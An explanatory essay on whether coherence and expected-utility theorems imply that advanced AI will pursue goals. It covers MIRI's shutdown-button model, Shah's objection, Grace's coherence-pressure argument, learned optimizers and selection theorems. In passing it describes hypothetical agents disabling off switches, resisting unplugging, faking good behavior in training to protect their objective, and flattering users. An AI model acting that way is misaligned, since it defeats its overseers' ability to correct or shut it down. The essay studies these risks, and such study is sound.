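In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford about MIRI's work. MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, includes his reason for describing future AIs with utility functions rather than in terms of reinforcement learning. He expected sufficiently advanced agents to act as though they had consistent utility functions, because by then people would have removed "most of the qualitatively bad behavior". But "most" leaves room for some violations of the axioms, and the representation theorems cover only agents that satisfy the axioms exactly.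 They don't show how closely an agent with a few remaining violations will resemble a maximizer.

He then described a robot whose task is to fill a cauldron, with a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even with this modest task, the robot never has a reason to stop, because it can always make itself slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. It keeps pouring water, and it builds more robots in case something happens to it. The example shows only what a robot with this design would do, since programmers write its utility function and nobody writes one for a trained network.

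Yudkowsky (2016), in *The AI Alignment Problem*, asked whether people who could formally specify the preferences of an "arbitrarily smart and powerful agent" could get it to put one strawberry on a plate safely. He also asked whether his audience could write a self-modifying agent that keeps its utility function, given a computer that could finish any finite calculation. If nobody can solve a problem even under those conditions, faster computers won't help, because people do not yet know what to program. Once someone can solve it, the remaining task is to find a method that needs less computation. In chess, for example, a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by checking every possible continuation to the end of the game. No real computer can do that, but people who understood the method could look for shortcuts.

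MIRI expected that a problem which remained unsolved with unlimited computing power would persist in real systems, which have less. This reasoning works for chess because real programs attempt the same task as the ideal one with fewer resources. It is less convincing for agents, because Yudkowsky himself gave limited computing power as the reason real agents cannot be perfectly coherent. Giving the agent unlimited computing power removes that obstacle, so the idealization assumes the coherence that one would need to show in a real system.

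People at MIRI knew that real systems might look very different. In a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, recorded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2013), one participant explaining MIRI's work said that the easiest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower algorithms, in contrast to a system designed from the ground up with safety in mind. This gave anyone hoping to build a safe system a reason to start on the theory early, but it also made it less certain that findings about a system designed that way would apply to the kluge.

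### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned the shutdown problem into a formal model. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent should obey the button, leave the decision to press it to the programmers, build only helpers and successors that also obey it, and otherwise do its normal work.

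Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent and that there is a 0.3 chance of a press. For a cost of 0.1, the agent can disable the button or provoke the programmers into pressing it, and either method always succeeds. Its expected utility then depends on how much shutdown is worth to it:

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9.9** | −0.1 |
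| 10 | **10** | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 11 | 10.3 | 9.9 | **10.9** |

If shutdown is worth nothing, the agent disables the button. Raising the value to 11 gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between about 9.67 and 10.14.

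The paper has a general formula for the lower limit:

v − (p × c) / d

Here v is the value of finishing after tampering (9.9), p is the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone (0.7), c is the value lost by tampering (0.1), and d is the amount by which tampering reduces the chance of a press (0.3). The result is 9.67. If tampering loses only 0.01, the acceptable range shrinks to about 9.97 to 10.01. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by tampering, so its programmers would have to set the value more exactly.

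One remedy, called utility indifference, is to give shutdown the same utility as the best outcome the agent could achieve by carrying on. The agent then gains nothing by steering toward either outcome, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.05, the agent gets 10 by ignoring the fault and 9.95 by fixing it. The approach was supposed to avoid this problem, since the first requirement in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is that the AI should want to preserve the switch.

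Yudkowsky described a more elaborate version at Stanford, in which a compensating term equalizes the best expected utilities with the button on and off. The agent would act as if the chance of a press were zero, so it would have no reason to keep the button connected or to create helpers that obey it. Researchers also looked for a policy that would be optimal given the chance of a press that the policy itself produces, but often no such policy exists. Yudkowsky called the problem open.

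Soares and colleagues found simpler remedies unsatisfactory. Penalizing an agent for deceiving its programmers gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that don't meet the definition of deception. Making the agent uncertain about its goal can also fail. They imagine an AI whose programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The AI would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

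Soares and colleagues assume coherence from the start of the paper. In a footnote, they define rational agents as those that maximize the expectation of some utility function, and they pose the shutdown problem for such agents. They chose the problem as a small model of correction in general and did not expect to attach literal shutdown buttons to real machines.

Some of their findings require less coherence than they assumed. An agent with rough preferences might still disable the button when shutdown is worth nothing to it, because the gap between 7 and 9.9 is wide. But the narrow range around 10 exists only for an agent that trades finishing against shutdown at a fixed rate and acts on differences as small as 0.1.

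## The objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that we cannot use coherence theorems to predict whether an AI will pursue goals, because anything an AI might do maximizes some utility function. Yudkowsky had concluded that people should reason about advanced agents as if they were coherent. Shah objected that we cannot predict anything from this advice without further assumptions.

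### A utility function for every policy

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. Take any policy and call it π. Shah's construction gives it a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π ends up in a history with utility 1, whatever the rest of the world does, so its expected utility is 1. That is the highest utility available, and a policy with any chance of departing from π does worse. So π maximizes expected utility, and the same argument works for any choice of π.

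A robot might only twitch, because its builder has connected its motors to a fixed list of random numbers. Suppose the list makes it twitch left, right and right in the first three seconds. If we give that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven possible sequences 0, the robot has maximized its utility. If it breaks down a second later, we can choose a utility function that favors histories in which it breaks down at that moment. If a passer-by offers the robot $100 to hold still, it won't respond, but it loses nothing by its own utility function, which gives money no weight.

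A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would be a different machine. Shah agreed that an intelligent version could be dangerous, since it might gather resources and resist being unplugged. The two robots could move identically for an hour, and both would be maximizing expected utility.

Other people had already noticed that a function like U always exists. Shah used it against a particular argument, which he later summarized in a comment on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021):

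1. We will have superintelligent agents.
2. They will follow principles of rationality, and so satisfy the axioms.
3. We can therefore model them as maximizing expected utility.
4. They will therefore seek resources, protect themselves and kill us all.

The third step is also true of the twitching robot, so the fourth does not follow from it. Shah thought Yudkowsky's Stanford talk gave the impression that this argument works, although a careful listener would notice that the AI in the talk has "objects of concern" from the start.

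### What the theorem leaves open

Shah described von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which he did not dispute, as a way to summarize an agent's choices. Ten possible outcomes give 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries over them. If the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out every choice it would make. But the theorem allows any ten numbers, and whether an agent is dangerous depends on which outcomes get high numbers.

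To check this intuition, he imagined a universe without chance and an AI that can predict it exactly. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so they would barely apply there, and the theorem would establish little more than that the AI's preferences are not circular. Someone who fears powerful AI would presumably fear it in that universe too, but it would be strange if non-circular preferences were enough to show that the AI will kill everyone.

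The worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster has a similar gap. A function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. It would be slightly wrong but nearly harmless. The worry is reasonable for errors about broad matters, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, but those errors arise in a special class of utility functions.

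Shah agreed that nobody would build a robot that only twitches, and he thought people probably would build goal-directed AI. But he pointed out that both expectations come from facts about people and engineering, not from the theorem. One might also object that the robot isn't intelligent. Shah answered that a machine could contain an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Anyone who refuses to call this machine intelligent has made the pursuit of goals part of the definition of intelligence, as Omohundro did.

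Shah's objection grants that the theorems exist and are relevant to exploitation, which *there are no coherence theorems* later denied.

### Choices that never repeat

Shah's construction assigns utilities to complete histories. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considered whether Yudkowsky's claim would hold under a different choice of outcomes. The axioms describe an agent's preferences between hypothetical lotteries at one moment, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting what people would see an agent do over time. Applying the axioms to that behavior requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

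If an agent's preferences are over complete histories, no behavior is incoherent. A traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco may prefer histories that contain a round trip.

The alternative is to assign utilities to states of the world, meaning snapshots of the universe at one instant. The value of being in state s is then

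V(s) = u(s) + max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where u(s) is the utility of the state itself, a is an action, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. In words, the value of a state is its own utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Ngo counts behavior as coherent in this sense if there is some u for which the agent always takes the best action. The round trip now looks like a mistake, because the traveler is back in San Francisco with $150 less, and she could have stayed there.

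But utility functions over states can't represent some sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't establish whether she succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. No theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and Ngo thought histories were the better model of what humans care about.

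A further difficulty is that the traveler returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip. If San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it are different states, her choices do not form a cycle. People normally ignore such differences. We would call someone inconsistent for refusing an ice cream and accepting it a second later, even though only the second offer comes with the memory of a refusal. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

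Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky's claim depends on grouping outcomes by the features that humans consider important. The theorems don't specify those features, so he preferred to stop using formal coherence as a predictor and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the overall argument. When he revised it, he added that an agent indifferent between all states can do anything without violating the axioms, and that sufficiently strange prior beliefs can justify any finite series of actions.

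The title of his post may go too far. An economist who offers a shopper apples or pears on Monday and again on Tuesday assumes that the day makes no difference, which makes the test for consistency well defined. That assumption is a judgment about what matters, like the one in Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart. We can make this judgment fairly safely for shoppers, but for an unfamiliar machine we have to guess what it responds to, and a wrong guess makes the test for coherence unreliable.

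### Ruling out strange utility functions

Several people tried to rescue the argument by restricting the utility functions. Suppose utility depends only on the state of the world, and that state includes no record of the agent's actions. Then no utility function can reward left-right-right as such, because the final state is the same after any sequence of twitches. Shah replied that he would first want to know why an AI would have preferences over states. There may be good reasons; for example, people want machines that get results. But anyone with such a reason can use it directly to argue that the AI will be goal-directed.

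Another proposal was to treat two histories as the same outcome unless some real optimization process is likely to favor one over the other. Nobody cares which random sequence of twitches a robot makes, so all the sequences count as one outcome, which rules out U. This solution works, but it requires knowing which differences matter to real optimization processes.

The last suggestion appeals to simplicity. A table listing the right action for every possible history would be larger than the physical universe, so no machine could use one. This is a good argument against an agent that looks up its actions in a stored, complicated version of U, but it does not rule out the twitching robot. That robot needs only some motors and a source of random numbers, even though the utility function we invented to describe it is complicated. Shah accepted the narrower point that any explicit utility function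 in a machine must be fairly simple, and that simple ones usually lead to goal-directed behavior. This would apply to a machine built like the cauldron robot, but not to a language model.

### When it helps to assume a goal

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed why people use utility functions, which is to make behavior easier to predict. Asking which move would help a chess program win is a much easier way to predict its next move than working through its code with pencil and paper. A utility function doesn't make the twitching robot easier to predict, because a program that modeled the whole universe and then picked the twitch with the highest U would be longer than one that printed "twitch" over and over, and no more accurate.

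Fernandez therefore suggested that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. "Best" could mean the least work for a particular observer or the shortest program that predicts the behavior. The choice of programming language changes the length of that program by at most a fixed amount. He expected most systems more intelligent than humans to meet this definition, and therefore to tend to seek computing power and protect themselves.

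Shah replied that a definition of this kind can reflect our ignorance. Some of his relatives find it easiest to predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want things, but this gives them no reason to fear a laptop takeover. This is a strong objection to the version that depends on a particular observer. The shortest-program version probably avoids it, since a laptop has a compact mechanical description whether or not its owner knows it. But Fernandez deferred explaining why he thought advanced systems would meet the definition.

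### Coherence as a pressure

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, accepted that any behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility. She argued that coherence is still informative about behavior, because pressure toward coherence can make some behavior more likely without making any of it impossible. She also thought Shah's construction was wrong to rely on behavior alone, because coherence also depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

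She compared two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees on where to go.

Her example of a machine is Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot use the gym in the morning. Perhaps Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each purchase, it has a reason to change.

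Grace's argument goes roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI will contain something like preferences, meaning mechanisms that push it toward some outcomes and away from others.
2. Some of these preferences will conflict, and the AI will waste things it values.
3. The waste will lead to changes. The AI may reform itself, its makers may redesign it, or more coherent rivals may displace it.
4. These changes will usually leave the AI wanting much the same things as before, with less conflict.
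5. An AI with less conflict pushes harder toward what it wants.

She concluded that pressure toward coherence is probably also pressure toward goal-directed behavior, and so at least weakly toward risk.

For the fourth premise, she imagined a creature that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls. She argued that after reform it would be more likely to value one at exactly twelve than to start preferring one particular sequence of trades or acquire some unrelated desire. For the fifth, she described a company that goes through three chief executives with different opinions about everything and spends its effort undoing its own policies. Her examples make both premises plausible as tendencies, but neither premise has been proved.

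The third premise is harder to assess. One commenter pointed out that coherence may take a lot of resources, so a creature that keeps falling for one money pump might adopt a simple trick against that pump and leave its other preferences alone. Assistant-Bot, for example, could stop talking to gym salespeople. Grace did not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though she noted that engineers have quickly built machines to do things that took evolution far longer.

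Makers can also put pressure on an AI to change when the AI itself has no reason to. An AI that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is coherent. But if its owner would never pay $13 for one, the two together lose money whenever the AI shops on a Tuesday, so the owner has a reason to change it.

### Shah and Ngo reply

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah said that she had misunderstood his objection. Her argument starts with a system that cares about something, and he did not dispute the reasoning from there. He objected to the earlier step of inferring from a system's intelligence alone that it cares about anything. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could be said to care about things, and he could imagine superintelligent expert systems that did not.

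Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals (having some drive toward something at least sometimes) and strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence pressures could move a system from weakly to strongly having goals. She guessed that these pressures have no effect on a system with no goals at all, and did not know how strongly they affect other systems. Shah agreed, and approved the summary Grace wrote for AI Impacts, which stated that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested that Shah retitle his own post "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something".

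Ngo objected that he did not know what it meant for a real agent to maximize expected utility, and he doubted that anyone did, though he did not think Grace's claim was false. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the agent, but when she tried to define a preference, she again relied on behavior, namely whether the preference tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes.

Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die from enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems showing how doctors could use such points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed about deciding whom to treat, but objected to using the points to design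 an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues.

The comparison is consistent with a modest use of utility functions. A rough summary of what a system favors may be enough to predict which of two jobs it will do first, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the system will resist every attempt to change it, because that claim is about how the system works inside.

### Where the missing assumption comes from

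In Soares and colleagues' model, whether the agent disabled its off switch depended on how much it valued shutdown. For an agent with Shah's utility function U, it depends on what the policy π does. If π leaves the switch alone, disabling it has a utility of 0.

Once we know what a system cares about, the theorems become useful again. A biologist might assume, from what she knows about bacteria, that energy matters to a bacterium searching for food and that it has no preference about its route. She can then work out how an efficient bacterium would swim and check whether real ones do. Shah accepted that the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious in particular cases like this.

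For AI systems, the corresponding facts would be what developers want and how they train their models. Reinforcement learning, for instance, could remove a preference for going in circles. Whether it does depends on the training and cannot be deduced from the theorems.

### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to quantify the intuitive notion of goal-directedness. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that calculates the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as a device. Orseau's group tested it only in small grid worlds. Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that was easier to compute.

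They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick it at random from all possible policies. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then choose a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

One of their test environments has ten states and four possible actions in each. There are therefore 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state, and random sampling produces any given one about once in a million draws. A policy that the other method produced once in 100,000 draws would score about 10. By Shah's construction, each of these policies is optimal for some reward function. But to score highly, a policy must be nearly optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions, so the measure is not trivial in the way that "maximizes some utility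 function" is.

In practice, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy came from a reward function rather than being random. If the two kinds of policy are equally common, the goal-directedness score is p / (1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives a score of 4. They generated 10,000 small environments and used optimal policies in half of them and random policies in the rest. The most useful feature for telling the policies apart was whether they took actions that left them in the same state. Policies with higher scores did this less and reached more states, much as other researchers had predicted for agents that seek power.

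They also tried a version for LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained some copies on math problems using the loss from one randomly chosen word fragment in each text, and others using the loss from every fragment. This was meant to imitate the difference between rare rewards, which call for planning ahead, and rewards at every step. A classifier using the models' internal activity could usually tell the two kinds of copies apart, and it still ranked them correctly when they had trained on a different set of math problems.

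The language-model result is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier detected how the researchers had trained a model, and a model that learned from one random fragment per text need not be trying to bring anything about. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for checking such a score, and they call their findings preliminary. The toy environments have a different limitation. Their scores depend on how the reward functions are drawn, and Xu and Rivera drew them uniformly. Someone who thinks AI systems are more likely to care about some outcomes than others should more often draw reward functions that favor those outcomes, and would then get different scores for the same policies.

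## Whether training selects for coherence, from 2019

The theorems alone can't show that a trained network will be coherent, so people who expect coherence need to identify a process that would produce it. Gradient descent might remove wasteful behavior during training, developers and customers might reject wasteful systems, or a system that can examine itself might repair its own preferences. Each process would correct different inconsistencies, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

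### What gradient descent can correct

Gradient descent can act on an inconsistency only if it comes up in training and lowers the score. Suppose developers reward a shopping agent for the value of the goods it brings home, minus what it pays. If the agent often pays to trade in a circle, those episodes (single attempts at a task) score lower, and training makes the circling less likely. Training does nothing to discourage circling among goods that the agent meets only after release, or circling whose fees the developers left out of the reward.

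Rare inconsistencies also escape. Suppose the reward averages about 1 per episode, and a particular inconsistency comes up in one episode per million and costs 5 percent of the reward. It lowers the average reward by

0.05 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00000005.

An equally costly inconsistency that came up in one episode in ten would lower the average by 0.005, which is 100,000 times as much.

The rare case may occur too seldom for the agent to learn from it, even though gradient descent responds to each batch of episodes and not to a long-run average. A run of ten million episodes would contain the case only about ten times. If luck and the difficulty of the task make rewards vary by about 0.5 from episode to episode, an average over ten episodes has a random error of about 0.16, three times the loss of 0.05. The error would shrink to the size of the loss only after about a hundred occurrences, which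 would take a hundred million episodes. The agent must also sometimes try the better action, or training has nothing to reinforce.

This estimate assumes that the inconsistency is separate from everything else the network does. If the same weights also produce the agent's choices in common situations, correcting those choices might also correct the rare inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed in 2021 about whether capable networks work this way.

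### What developers and customers can correct

A released system encounters many situations that were not in its training. If a booking assistant moves a traveler from one flight to another and back, charging a fee each time, she will complain even if nothing similar happened in training. This pressure toward coherence comes from the people who pay for the system, so it applies to waste that they notice and care about.

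Companies also choose between whole systems. An airline may keep an assistant with inconsistent preferences because it is better than its rivals at everything else. Or the airline may limit the assistant to one change per booking, which stops the fees without changing the assistant's preferences.

Commercial pressure can even favor inconsistency. A chatbot that agrees with two customers who hold opposite political views may keep both as subscribers, while a consistent chatbot risks losing one of them. Developers could deliberately train a model to satisfy the axioms, but then its coherence would result from their choice rather than from competition.

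### What a system can correct in itself

Self-repair, the process Omohundro described, could also correct inconsistencies that have never caused a loss, because the pressure to correct them comes from the system's own preferences. But the system needs a way to make lasting changes to itself. Language models do not ordinarily edit their own weights while they work, though one might leave instructions for later runs or help train a successor.

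People who expect self-repair argue that a capable system whose decisions come from a jumble of habits would reorganize those habits to get more of what it wants. Humans do something like this when they settle on one career after wavering between two. Skeptics reply that most people would presumably refuse a pill that turned them into a maximizer of one simple utility function, because it would remove things they care about. Someone wavering between careers can stop wasting tuition fees on two degrees without deciding how much money friendship is worth. Likewise, an agent that wants to avoid a particular loss can make a small change, and it has a reason to reject a larger one that overrides its present values.

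Even an agent that leaves its own values alone might build a separate machine that maximizes expected utility. Skeptics reply that nobody knows how to design a competent maximizer, because capable systems are trained rather than designed. But engineers can put a trained model inside a program that asks it for plans, scores each plan and carries out the best one, which weakens this reply. The result would be an inefficient maximizer, but people could improve it. So someone may eventually build a coherent system on purpose, even if training alone never produces one.

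### Learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when gradient descent would produce a network that does its own optimizing. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Deep Blue was an optimizer, but programmers wrote its search. They call a network a "mesa-optimizer" if it acquires this kind of search through training.

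"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that varied tasks are likely to favor learned search. A network that memorized a response to every situation would need many weights, whereas a search procedure is compact and can find responses to new situations. A limit on computing time favors ready-made responses instead, because they produce an answer faster. These arguments concern what training is likely to find, and the paper does not prove that training will find a search procedure.

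A network that ran a single search with a single objective would closely resemble the idealized agent, but its objective might still differ from the reward. In one of the paper's examples, developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent would earn the same reward whether it looked for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, an agent that had learned to look for red things would go to the object, perhaps very competently.

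Hubinger and colleagues also describe a network whose objective concerns what happens after the current episode, and which predicts that training could change that objective. It would behave well in training to protect the objective, and developers would see no low scores to correct. This is a serious possibility, but it requires an objective stable enough for the network to protect from one episode to the next, so it is not evidence that training produces stable objectives.

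Learned search also does not guarantee coherence in the sense of the axioms. A neural network that makes deliveries might search for the shortest route when it drives and the lowest price when it buys fuel, yet value an hour of its time inconsistently. It would contain two optimizers, but its choices between time and money could still form a cycle.

### Selection theorems

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed that researchers look for what he called selection theorems, which would establish what kinds of agents a process like evolution, training or a market favors across a broad class of environments. He was interested in the agents' internal parts, including how they represent goals and what they know about the world, because a description that fits any behavior gives no information about those parts.

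A well-known result about betting shows how selection can favor agents with a particular utility function. Suppose bettors can stake any share of their money on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Heads doubles the stake, and tails loses it. A bettor who maximizes expected money stakes everything in every round, since each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. The chance that he still has any money after 20 rounds is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of her money stakes 20 percent each time, and in the long run her money grows by about 2 percent a round. After enough rounds, bettors like her will hold nearly all the money.

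Here competition has favored a specific utility function that nobody programmed. But the result depends on each round's money carrying over to the next. If an employer gave every bettor a fresh $100 each round and collected whatever was left, bettors who staked everything would earn the employer more on average. Training an AI on separate episodes may be closer to the employer's arrangement than to the casino, so we need to know how the selection works before we can tell which utility function it favors.

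In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible never chooses at random. Their theorem is famous for a much stronger conclusion, that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem doesn't establish this. A controller that took the same action in every situation would also never choose at random, without having learned anything.

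### What a competent agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions when that environment changes in many different ways.

We can see how the proof works from an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella. Say its utilities make the umbrella worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 40 percent. We tell the agent that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, and we raise q until the agent picks up the umbrella. If it switches at q = 0.25, then

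0.25 + 0.75 × r = 0.4,

where r is the natural chance of rain. So r is 0.2, and the agent must have been acting on that figure, whether or not it stores the number anywhere. Interventions on other variables reveal what causes what. If someone jams a barometer at "stormy", an agent that understands the cause of barometer readings ignores it.

The calculation works only because we knew that 40 percent was the agent's threshold. Richens and Everitt assume that the task has a single known utility function and that the agent makes one decision, which does not alter the environment. They prove that the agent's knowledge is accurate if the agent does well by this utility function, but they don't prove that an agent must have a utility function.

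The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act over many steps. The agent receives a goal from outside, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and raise the alarm", and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal has depth n if it can require up to n sub-goals in order. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is a kind of failure rate. The theorem then limits how far the agent's implicit knowledge can be from the truth. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

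√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have an accurate model if it does that well on deep enough goals.

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Roughly, we might ask a robot to make a sticky door open either at most k times in 100 pushes or more than k times, and have it commit to one of these at the start. A competent robot commits to whichever is more likely. If its choice changes when k passes 30, we can infer that it estimates the door opens about 30 percent of the time.

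The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices give no information about these probabilities. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

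The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also doesn't require the agent to be as general, since its proof uses only goals that offer a choice between two alternatives.

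These are good selection results because they link a demanding kind of competence to an internal feature without assuming that the agent obeys the axioms, which Richens and colleagues note that current agents violate. But the results don't support the claim that competent agents have a single utility function. In the 2025 theorem, the agent is given its goal, as a taxi driver is given a destination. A driver who can reach every address in the city must know the streets, but we can't infer from this where she would choose to go herself. Richens and colleagues add that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

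### One general pattern or many particular skills

In online conversations in September 2021, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about what comes with competence. Yudkowsky held that hard problems have a common structure, in that solving one means searching for actions whose results score well. He thought training that produces this ability for one purpose would tend to make it available for others. He compared this to driving, where nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars without bringing it very close to driving blue ones. But he allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a vast number of memorized patterns with a lot of search.

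Ngo thought that AI systems could understand mathematics and science better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue large goals. Humans evolved under the need to survive all day in a physical environment, and developers don't train a network to prove theorems that way. He imagined an agent that could run experiments well for hours or days but would lose track of its purpose within a week, because its training had never rewarded a long memory.

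Yudkowsky's view, if correct, undermines the estimate of one in a million. He told Ngo that "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple", and that a simple pattern can carry over to situations unlike the ones that produced it. His example was the Apollo program. Evolution shaped people to survive on the savanna, and their descendants went to the moon. On this view, an agent that had learned a general way of weighing costs against benefits would handle the rare case correctly the first time, even if that case had put no pressure on it during training.

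Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others and favor actions likely to bring about what they want most. He added that the theory predicts people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. For AI, he predicted that a large network trained until it solved many novel problems would, by default and roughly, multiply the value it places on results by its estimate of their probability, and divide its limited resources between plans accordingly. Ngo did not think explaining familiar facts was enough, because clever people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits data they already had. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, so one has to reason from what is already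 known about them, though he agreed that he would be more certain if the subject were thermodynamics.

Ngo's request was reasonable, because most of Yudkowsky's examples fit a much looser theory. Someone can find a way around a regulation and still make the Allais choices. The moon landing is evidence that people can steer toward distant outcomes, but not much evidence that their preferences obey the independence axiom. A more direct test would be to train a network out of its inconsistent choices in one kind of task, such as buying groceries, and see whether it then chose more consistently in an unrelated one, like scheduling nurses. Yudkowsky's picture implies that much of the improvement should carry over.

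### Tendencies that depend on context

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, which implies less spreading. In this theory, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, and reinforcement strengthens whatever influences were active shortly before a reward. A baby who happens to get some juice and enjoys the sugar becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in view. With more experience, the child may learn to ask for juice or look for it in the kitchen. Pope and Turner call such a bundle of influences a shard, and a person has many, including some for friends and some for safety.

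The same reasoning applies to a network in reinforcement learning. An update makes rewarded actions more likely in similar situations, but it doesn't compare the network's behavior across different situations. A network could learn to be frugal when shopping and generous when writing grant proposals, and training would leave both tendencies in place if each scored well where it occurred.

Some people who find this persuasive suspect that fixed, unified goals are unnatural for any intelligent system. Like Soares, they cite evolution, which selected for one thing but produced animals that value many things. They ask why evolution didn't produce a unified utility function if that is the best design.

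The animal evidence counts against the idea that strong selection on one measure produces one goal. It is weaker evidence about how coherent a more capable system would become. Animals have small brains and little ability to alter themselves, and humans, who have the most foresight, also make budgets and long-term plans. Defenders of the premise can also rely on Yudkowsky's weaker claim, which does not require perfect coherence.

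Under shard theory, an agent with many context-dependent values can still avoid strategies that are worse by the standard of all of them, such as paying for a circular trip that serves none of them. It would differ most from the idealized agent in not needing to settle trade-offs it never faces.

### Constraints that training preserves

Training can sometimes maintain a violation of the axioms. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington considers agents with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Such an agent multiplies the severity of a violation by its probability and rounds the result, so it can ignore very small risks. It compares acts on this rounded figure first and uses expected value only to break ties.

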